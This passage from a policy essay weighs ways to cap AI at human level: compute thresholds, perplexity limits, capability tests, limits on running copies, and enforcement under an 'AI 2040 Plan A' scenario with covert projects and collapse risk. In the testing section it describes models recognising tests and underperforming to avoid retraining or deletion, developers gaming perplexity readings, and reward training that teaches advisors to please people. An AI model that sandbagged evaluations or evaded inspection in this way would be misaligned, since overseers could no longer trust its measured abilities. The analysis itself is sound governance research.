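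Some people have tried to avoid these problems by defining AGI in terms of money. According to Fortune (2026), Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, judging by whether AI could build a company worth $1 billion, even if the company did not stay that valuable. Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. An accountant can check such figures, unlike a standard such as "virtually all". But they don't reliably show how capable or dangerous a system is, since a weak system can sell well and a dangerous one may never be sold.

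### AI is already above and below the line

The definitions are harder to use because AI improves unevenly. By late 2026 it was clearly superhuman at some of the hardest intellectual work but still fell short of a good employee at other work.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz). The month before, AI from both OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of simple logical conditions. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of values to choose. *A 2^o(n) Time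 Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of a faster method with no human input.

AI is also ahead of experts in part of AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 experts the same eight open-ended research tasks. They chose experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. AI's efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

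The research group Epoch AI got quite different results when it gave models its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, so whether they counted as human level on that task depended on which human they were compared with.

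*TasteVal* and Epoch AI's test both concern research, so even a single occupation is too broad to have one level. Choosing the next experiment is a narrow decision with a measurable result. Judging which of twenty findings deserves a reader's attention is harder to score, which may be why AI has been slower to learn it. Anyone writing a cap today would have to decide how to treat models that are ahead of humans in the first skill and behind them in the second.

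A rule that AI be no better than people at anything would force lawmakers to roll back existing skills, withdraw the models that prove theorems and probably ban chess programs too. An AI advisor would have to make human mistakes in arithmetic, which would make it less reliable than a calculator for that work. Few people would obey such a rule, and it would do little for safety, because skill at arithmetic is not why people fear AI.

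A rule could instead set a separate ceiling for each field. AI could be unlimited in mathematics or medicine, but no better than capable people at persuasion, hacking or AI research. This would target the actual dangers and let people keep most of what they already use. But skills in a general model are hard to separate. Aguirre notes that GPT-4's developers trained it to produce accurate text, and it gained many abilities they had neither intended nor predicted. Genewein and colleagues cite AI's recent discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, that could let an ordinary user of a computer gain control of it. The AI also drafted repairs, but an attacker needs the same skill to find the flaws. A ceiling on hacking would have to limit either programming ability or what people may ask for.

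A cap could also apply only once AI's weakest important skills reach human level. This is roughly what "virtually all tasks" means in practice, and it would leave every current model legal. It would also take effect very late. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AI that matches the median person at everything to be superhuman at many tasks already, and the same would be true of the first to match top experts at everything. In the no-deal scenario described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, superintelligence arrives only two months after top-expert AI. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the step from expert to beyond the greatest geniuses is smaller than the one AI has already taken, from below a child's level to an expert's. Chess and Go programs went from beating some professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. If inspectors took a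 few months to agree that the last weak skill had reached human level, they could be too late.

Separate ceilings for a few dangerous skills seem the best of these options, with a limit on overall ability as a backstop. One of those skills would be AI research, which an advisors-only rule would probably have to bar anyway. *TasteVal* suggests that a ceiling on AI research would already require rolling back some existing AI, or at least forbidding people to use it.

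### Speed and numbers

Even if lawmakers solved all of these problems, and no AI system ever gave a better answer than the best human expert, a kind of superintelligence might still emerge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three kinds in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance across many general fields is far beyond that of anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Definitions of human level mostly concern quality, so a rule based on them would do little to prevent the other two kinds.

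The work a group of AI systems does in a year, measured in person-years, is the number of copies multiplied by their speed relative to a human. A million copies, each as good as an expert and ten times as fast, would do ten million person-years of work a year if they worked the 2,000 hours of a full-time employee. If they ran all 8,760 hours of the year, the figure would be nearly 44 million.

For comparison, Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so at least ten times faster. Fifty thousand experts would put in 500,000 person-years over that decade. The million copies, working at ten million person-years a year, would do the same amount of work in about 18 days. Together they could meet this definition even though no single copy was better than an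 expert.

The comparison somewhat overstates what the machines could do. It only works for problems that people can divide into many parts. If each step depends on the one before, extra copies do not help, and ten years of expert thought still takes a year at ten times human speed. Clinical trials and parliamentary votes hardly speed up. Unlike a million different experts, a million copies of one model also tend to share the same blind spots. If the model is poor at noticing which findings matter, more copies may produce more findings without identifying the important ones.

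However, copies have advantages that human teams lack. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can duplicate a model's memory along with its code, so they can train one specialist and have thousands the same day. Copies can also pass what they learn directly to one another, while human experts spend much of their time in meetings to share knowledge and do so less effectively.

A cap on quality alone would also let the number of AI copies keep growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that AI's total cognitive work was growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade continued for another decade, the world could run ten billion times as many copies as it can today.

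Plan A lets the AI population grow very quickly, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments in the scenario eventually use tradable permits for computing power and robots to hold growth to about one doubling a year. Kokotajlo does not count this limit among the plan's core principles, but it slows growth in the number of AIs, which the cap on ability cannot do. Even at one doubling a year, the population would be 32 times larger after five years.

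Bostrom thought that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the other two. If so, a large enough workforce of expert-level AIs would eventually invent something smarter than an expert. A commenter on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* objected that millions of expert-level AIs would produce superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. The reply was that the plan regulates AI research on legal computers and opens it to inspection, so nobody could secretly use those AIs for it. That is a fair answer, but it relies on restricting how the AIs are used, not on the level of the cap.

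A definition for a human-level cap therefore has to limit several things besides the quality of one answer. It should set how much time and money a model gets during testing, and require inspectors to test it with the memory, tools and wrappers that people will give it. It should also limit how fast copies run and how many work together, and forbid them from doing AI research. Some of these limits are easier to state precisely than "human level". Inspectors can count copies more easily than they can agree on whether an essay is as good as the best economist's. A limit on compute would restrict both the speed and the number of copies.

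A limit on the total number of copies would be too blunt. If a hundred million people each consulted an advisor for ten minutes a day, spread evenly over the day, about 700,000 copies would be running at any moment. That is nearly as many as in the example above, but each copy would be talking with one person at about that person's reading speed. The rule should allow this but forbid the same copies from working together overnight on a single project.

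## What could be measured to keep a model below the cap?

Inspectors would have to measure something that rises with ability, because they cannot measure "human level" directly. They could count the compute used to train a model, check how well it predicts text, test what it can do, or limit the compute it uses when it runs. Training compute is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a loose guide to ability. Tests are a much closer guide, but a model can fail them on purpose.

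### Training compute

A compute limit is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that no training run may exceed. Regulators can apply it without an agreed definition of intelligence, and they can do so before a model exists because a developer has to arrange the chips and electricity in advance.

They do have to agree on which operations count. In *Compute accounting technical details*, Aguirre proposes counting every computation that could have affected the finished model, including data preparation and later fine-tuning. If a company trains a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation, he adds the larger model's training to the total. Otherwise the small model could inherit much of the large one's ability while appearing to have used very little computation. He excludes trial runs that people examine and discard.

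Aguirre would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a limit a thousand times lower, at 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³. Some models that were already public in 2025 took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 4 × 10²⁴.

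The two limits are so far apart because they have different purposes. Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to stop dangerous human-level AI unless the limit is quite low. The draft treaty is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. Its limits are cautious guesses, since nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Neither figure is based on an estimate of how much compute human-level AI would need.

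Developers can also choose how to use a compute budget. Aguirre expects that under a cap they might use half of it to train a general model and the other half to make that model very good at a few things. The result would be superhuman in a narrow field and nearly human elsewhere. He regards this as a benefit, and in medicine it would be. But if the narrow field were persuasion or AI research, the model would defeat the purpose of the cap while staying within the compute limit.

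### How better methods erode a threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. The draft treaty relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of fixed size would, after *t* years, match what a run 3ᵗ times larger could achieve at the start. After five years the factor is 243, so a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that originally took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After a little over six years, it would match what a run at Aguirre's much higher limit could achieve at the start.

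Regulators could lower the threshold to compensate, and Aguirre would give an international agency the power to do so. But they would have to cut it by two thirds every year. In just over four years, a threshold of 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²², the level below which the draft treaty requires no monitoring. Eventually the threshold would be low enough to cover ordinary consumer computers.

If algorithms improve steadily, a computation threshold can be lowered on a schedule, but a sudden advance could make a safe threshold unsafe with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

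For these reasons the draft treaty also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Training runs large enough to need monitoring could use only methods from an approved list, and inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in such a run would treat it as evidence of banned research.

Such a ban would have to be broad. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the published training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains simply multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is slower than the treaty's estimate, although large models may behave differently. A ban that covered only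 recipes would have missed most of the improvement. The treaty does restrict methods of collecting and generating training data, but this part would be hard to police because many businesses clean and filter text for ordinary reasons.

Developers can also improve a model's answers without more training by letting it reason for longer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would miss this shift. The treaty places few limits on running models because it is supposed to stop development before they become dangerous to run, and such limits would require more invasive controls. A human-level cap would allow models much closer to being dangerous, so it would need those controls.

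### Perplexity

Regulators could avoid part of the erosion by measuring what training achieves instead of how much computation it takes. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity for this. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pretraining teaches it to predict the next one. Perplexity measures how badly it does so on text it has not seen. Researchers usually report the logarithm, also called the pretraining loss:

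log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token it had to predict, p₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model that has seen "I" gives "really" a probability of 0.5, then "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.92 and 1.61, and their average is 1.07. A perfect predictor would score zero.

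Pachocki published readings for OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The middle column below shows each reading converted to the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
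| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| About 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, by Pachocki's forecast |

He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity can track general intelligence even when AI systems do much of the development. Developers would agree on a minimum perplexity and keep their models from going below it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

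Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would not loosen as pretraining became more efficient. If a new method halved the computation needed to reach 0.70, the developer would still have to stop at 0.70.

But nobody knows which perplexity reading corresponds to human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which readings (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear around 0.70, and thinks developers may not be testing for those abilities. Regulators could use perplexity to hold pretraining near its current level, but they could not work out beforehand how far to let it go.

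Developers would also have to measure log-perplexity precisely. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), log-perplexity at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so an error of a few hundredths could change when a developer had to stop by several months.

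### Objections to a perplexity limit

The most damaging objection is that perplexity misses post-training, the later stage in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, write code and complete long tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and later o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that they scored 127 and 149 for capability. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes another of Kaplan's examples, in which GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

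Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built almost everything OpenAI released up to late 2025, including its first reasoning models.

A limit on pretraining alone might also make AI less safe. Kaplan expects companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Greater reliance on rewards would be a particular worry for people deliberating with AI advisors, because a badly chosen reward could teach an advisor to please people instead of informing them.

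Developers could also make the reading look worse than it should. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z because it gives zero probability to any token containing it. The model's perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick easily, but they would have more trouble with a company that switched to a different training objective for plausible technical reasons. Larsen and colleagues would therefore let auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability appears.

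Models from different companies are hard to compare because each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, and the negative logarithms for the whole page add up to 120 for each. If one tokenizer cuts the page into 120 tokens, the reading is 1.0. If the other cuts it into 160, the reading is 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, the first model would look like GPT-3.5, and the second like one that makes breakthroughs in mathematics. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for this, and people at OpenAI quickly replied that such an adjustment was easy.

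There are also doubts about the test data. OpenAI concedes that its sample is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Newer models also train on more code, so they might improve more on a sample of code than at other things. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. It would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict it misleadingly well. Finally, nobody knows how low perplexity can go, since some of any text is unpredictable. Near that floor, a tiny drop in perplexity might accompany a large gain in ability.

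Despite all this, Larsen and colleagues would welcome a perplexity limit as one part of a larger set of rules. They are more worried that it leaves out post-training. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then probably build something smarter even with the limit in place.

### How much would models improve under a fixed perplexity?

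Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. He took every open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning model for which he could find both the pretrained base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. He left out one model that was too big for his computer. The remaining 19 were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

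He measured each base model's log-perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's index score from its release date and its base model's perplexity. The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores. The date term shows how much models improve when perplexity stays the same.

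Models at fixed perplexity improved by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52 percent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. The results varied little with the kind of text Ivanov used, which somewhat weakens the objection that OpenAI tested its models only on code.

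Over a five-year cap, 6.9 points a year add up to 34.5 points, or between 24 and 45 using the ends of the confidence interval. According to Epoch AI, which runs the index, the reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, about 17 points higher. Models could improve by about twice that much during the cap without breaking the rule. With no cap, at 13.3 points a year, a 34.5-point improvement would take about 2.6 years, so the five-year cap would delay progress by only about 2.4 years.

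Regulators could allow for this drift by starting with weaker models. But if they wanted models to be no better than Gemini 3 Pro at the end of the five years, the first ones would have to score about 119, far below o1-mini. Few people would accept such weak advisors, and better ones are already in use.

The true drift could be much larger or smaller. Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to the leading companies' closed models. It also describes a period when nobody was enforcing a limit. With pretraining frozen, companies would move money and researchers into post-training, and models might improve faster than 6.9 points a year, so he concludes that a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Drift could also be slower, because reasoning models were still new in 2025 and early 2026, and the easiest gains may already have been made. Some developers of open models may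 also have trained them on the output of stronger closed models, which would be harder if everyone faced the same limit.

Nineteen models over 18 months are also little data for a five-year forecast, and an index point doesn't always represent the same amount of ability. But even the low end of the interval gives a drift of 24 points, more than the difference between o1-mini and Gemini 3 Pro. Ivanov observes that halving progress may be the right amount of slowing. A limit that did so could be valuable for pacing AI, but it would not hold AI at one level while people deliberated.

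### Testing what models can do

Inspectors could instead test finished models against separate ceilings for dangerous skills, with a maximum score on a broad index as a backstop. Tests detect improvements from any source. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's perplexity readings showed almost none of this acceleration.

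In 2026 the measures diverged in the other direction. Perplexity at OpenAI began to fall much faster, but two capability indices stayed on their earlier trends. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, the research organisation METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use additional output. A regulator would have missed the 2024 change by relying on perplexity alone, and might have missed the 2026 change by relying on the capability indices alone.

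Tests also show that a model is over the cap only once it exists, when someone can steal it or use it in secret. Developers would therefore need to test at intervals during training and stop somewhat below the cap. Perplexity could help, since Kaplan considers it a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Another limit is that inspectors can only test for abilities they have thought of.

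The hardest problem is that models may do worse on a test than they could. Sometimes the testers ask poor questions or allow too little time, and sometimes the developer has trained the model to fail. A model may also recognise a test and hold back, if it has acquired goals that a high score would endanger. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them.

A cap would make a model's abilities harder to measure, because both the company and the model would have a reason to make the model look weak. Companies normally want their models to score high, and buyers would notice if a model couldn't do what its maker advertised. Under a cap, a company could lose its product if the model scored high, and the model might be retrained or deleted.

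Inspectors could test for hidden ability by briefly training the model on examples of good work. If it already has the ability, its performance should jump, while a model that lacks the skill should improve slowly. They could also compare its scores with the quality of its everyday work. Finally, they could check the measures against one another, using a formula like Ivanov's to predict roughly what a model should score given its perplexity and release date. A model that scored far lower would deserve a closer look, though a prediction based on 19 models would not be enough to prove wrongdoing.

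### Running compute and copies

Even if every model stayed below the cap, many fast copies of one model could do superhuman work together. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, suggests that chips could meter how much a model runs, limit its speed and restrict which other chips they exchange data with. He would limit any one AI system to 10²⁰ operations per second.

That limit would still allow millions of copies of a model to work together as one system. A model needs roughly two operations per active parameter to produce a token, so a copy with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹² operations a second to write ten tokens a second, about as fast as a quick reader reads. At perfect efficiency, the limit would allow 50 million such copies. Real computers are much less efficient, but even at 10% efficiency it would allow five million. To hold a project to a thousand copies, regulators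 would need a limit of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which two of Nvidia's H100 chips can deliver at full speed.

A total for each data centre would therefore be as blunt as a limit on the total number of copies, because it would not show whether the copies were working together. Aguirre's accounting method is better because it adds up the computation of all the AI systems that contributed to an answer. It also tracks how quickly that total grows from one answer to the next. An hour of advice on pensions would add little, but if thousands of copies worked together overnight, all their computation would count towards the result. Inspectors using this method would have to know which copies had exchanged information, which is much harder than measuring a data centre's electricity use.

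### The nearest thing to a usable rule

The most workable rule would combine all four measures and require developers to stop at whichever limit they reached first. Regulators would set a ceiling on training compute, count post-training and distillation towards it, and lower the ceiling every year as methods improved. An independent body would measure the model's per-character perplexity on secret text and halt pretraining if it fell below an agreed level. Inspectors would test the model after pretraining and at intervals during post-training, above all for skill at AI research. A separate limit would cap the computation that linked copies of the model could use on one task.

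Kaplan recommends something close to this. He would track perplexity together with the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. A high test score should be enough to stop a developer, but a low one should never justify exceeding the limits on compute or perplexity, because companies could then gain by making their models fail the tests.

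The rule would still need limits on research. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that if regulators restrict only the models companies train, better methods will keep accumulating unused. Larsen and colleagues call this an algorithmic overhang. It resembles a compute overhang, but the stockpile is of ideas, which are easier to steal than chips. If the cap collapsed after five years, whoever had those methods could make up much of the lost progress very quickly.

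## Could rival companies and states be held to the cap?

A company or country that stops at a cap lets any rival that keeps going overtake it. Inspectors could probably police a cap in large, known data centres if the US and China both wanted them to. Keeping both countries in the agreement for years would be harder. Under Plan A, the most detailed scheme for enforcing a limit, the agreement's collapse might do more damage the longer it had lasted.

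### How long from human level to superhuman?

An AI system that matches human AI researchers can help build its successor. The successor is a better researcher, so the next round of improvement takes less time unless something else slows it down. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that getting from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take a few months to a year, though he stressed that this was very uncertain.

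AI already speeds up AI research. The research organisation METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, so a year of progress at the old pace would take about seven months. This speedup is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

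All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They mean AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. Before this update, Kokotajlo expected this soonest, and he gave it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert AI before 2028.

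The forecast depends heavily on a rough estimate for one company. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up Anthropic's progress by only about a quarter. *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the technology writer Ramez Naam, who thinks returns to AI research diminish too steeply for software improvements alone to cause an explosion. If he is right, the interval could last years, and a cap would be much easier to police.

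But even a year would give governments very little time. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. If the new forecast is right, inspectors would need it in 2027.

The US could not gain much time by acting alone. Kokotajlo estimates that American companies are about six months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies stopped at the cap, Chinese companies would pass it about six months later, unless the US sabotaged their work or cut off their chip supply. *AI 2040* considers both options but recommends a deal.

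### How Plan A would enforce a limit

Plan A assumes each government will cheat if it can. Enforcement starts with chips, because training advanced AI takes huge numbers of them and very few firms can make them. Nvidia and Huawei design chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China manufacture them. The two governments would order such firms to supply only licensed customers, and would put inspectors in the factories.

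The next step is to find the chips that already exist. Most are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors should be able to find most of the others through customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Owners would then move their chips to licensed sites, where inspectors from the other country could check that the monitoring equipment was in place and nobody had tampered with it.

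Kokotajlo described two kinds of site to Lawfare. One kind would serve customers, whose conversations would stay as private as they are today. Slow connections between the chips at these sites would make it very inefficient to train a model there. Companies would do their research and training at the other kind and publish everything they did there.

Inspectors could check a random sample of computations instead of every one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a technical design published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that taps on the network record evidence of what the chips do. The records are fixed in advance so that nobody can alter them later, and inspectors check the sample on computers with no outside connection. If 1 percent of the recorded jobs break the rules and a check always exposes a bad one, the chance that 500 random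 checks find no violations is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. The taps would have to capture everything, because the checks would miss any job that was not recorded.

Open research would let scientists around the world look for violations too, so the deal would not depend on a few regulators who might lack expertise or favour certain companies. It would also weaken the motive to race, since no company could keep a better algorithm to itself. But according to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has conceded that openness would not slow research enough by itself and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators. A covert project could also read whatever law-abiding companies published.

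The last part of the plan is a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. The US would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Either government could shut down the sites with kill switches. If the deal broke down, both countries would lose the data centres built under it and be left with roughly the chips they had at the start. Kyle Corbitt, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds the politics naive and cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country.

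### What a covert project could do

If inspectors found 98.5 percent of the chips, a covert project could hold up to 1.5 percent. That is near the pessimistic end of the AI Futures Project's own estimate, which is that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the US getting clear evidence. In the scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2029, so the hidden share would be equal to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. In one branch, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000.

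The group estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, mainly because it would have so little compute. One author wrote in the discussion under *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before the deal. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that research goes about three times slower with a tenth of the compute. By that rule, it would go about five times slower with a thirtieth, so the project would need ten years to do what a leading lab could do in two.

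The estimate also depends on several other assumptions:

- The covert project gets little help from legal AI systems, because monitors would notice anyone using them for secret AI research.
- Few useful methods leak to it. Plan A makes legal AI more capable mainly by adding compute, which a covert project cannot copy, and restricts better algorithms, which it could.
- Nobody discovers a radically more efficient way to build AI.
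- The deal starts early enough. In the scenario it starts about a year before AI can take over the work of a company's software engineers, and the authors would worry much more about covert projects if it started after that.

The November forecast makes the last assumption doubtful. If AI systems surpass the best human researchers in 2027, a deal signed in 2029 would come after the point when the authors would start to worry much more. A covert project could begin with AI systems that were already excellent researchers, so the estimate of more than a decade would no longer apply. Nor would it apply if governments agreed on a human-level cap only once AI had reached that level.

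Smuggling gives some idea of how well governments track chips today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power and more than the covert project has in that branch of the scenario. Customer records would be a poor guide to where these chips are, because smugglers resell them to someone other than the recorded buyer.

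However, export controls are much weaker than Plan A. China has no reason to help the US enforce them, while under Plan A it would have agreed to inspections. Smuggled chips also wear out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that a chip lasts about five years, so a project using them for more than a decade would have to replace all its chips at least once while inspectors were watching the factories.

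The authors estimate about a 10 percent chance that a covert project will reach top-expert level undetected before 2040. They think the deal is much more likely to fail openly, and estimate about a 50 percent chance that it will dissolve or become much weaker by then.

### Chips that pile up during the pause

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that a deal that collapsed could be worse than no deal. Plan A holds back software while companies keep adding chips. If the deal failed, they could turn all those chips to AI research at once.

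Davidson uses the scenario's figures for compute, which grows by a factor of about 100 from 2030 to the start of 2033 and by about another 100 by 2040, or 10,000 in all. He also uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than one in 2030. An explosion in 2040, after four tenfold increases, would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster than one in 2030, which Davidson rounds to 600.

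Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower figure, saying that each tenfold increase makes research about three times faster. The table applies both figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year the deal collapses | Compute relative to 2030 | Length if each tenfold step gives 5 times the speed | Length if each tenfold step gives 3 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
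| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The shortest times are hard to believe. Researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before they can design the next, and extra chips do not always shorten the wait. To fit a year of progress into a day, they would have to avoid nearly every such delay on the first attempt. But even a month-long intelligence explosion would be too fast for most governments to respond to.

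The stock of unused algorithms would grow too, and companies would have published even those regulators considered too dangerous to use. Many more companies and countries would have enough chips for a fast explosion of their own. Each might fear that another would start first, and a government that expected a rival to have superintelligence within a week would be strongly tempted to break the deal before the rival did.

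How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson argues that if an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one cannot make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

The blogger Peter McCluskey expects the risk to depend less on the explosion's speed than on how well researchers understand alignment when it starts, and that understanding should improve with each year of the pause. He also points out that an explosion need not go as fast as the chips allow, since people and AI systems have some influence over its speed.

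This is a good reply if researchers make a lot of progress during the pause and can apply it quickly. But governments and companies in a new race would be under great pressure to skip safety work, as they are now. The reply is also weaker for an advisors-only cap than for Plan A. If the rule barred AI from AI research, safety research might advance much more slowly, and people might not be much better prepared if the cap collapsed after ten years.

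An advisors-only cap, though, would need enough chips to answer people's questions, but not the 10,000-fold growth in chips that Plan A uses for safety research and the economy. Governments could freeze the number of chips when the cap began, so most of the chips that a violator could use to exceed the cap would never be built.

### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

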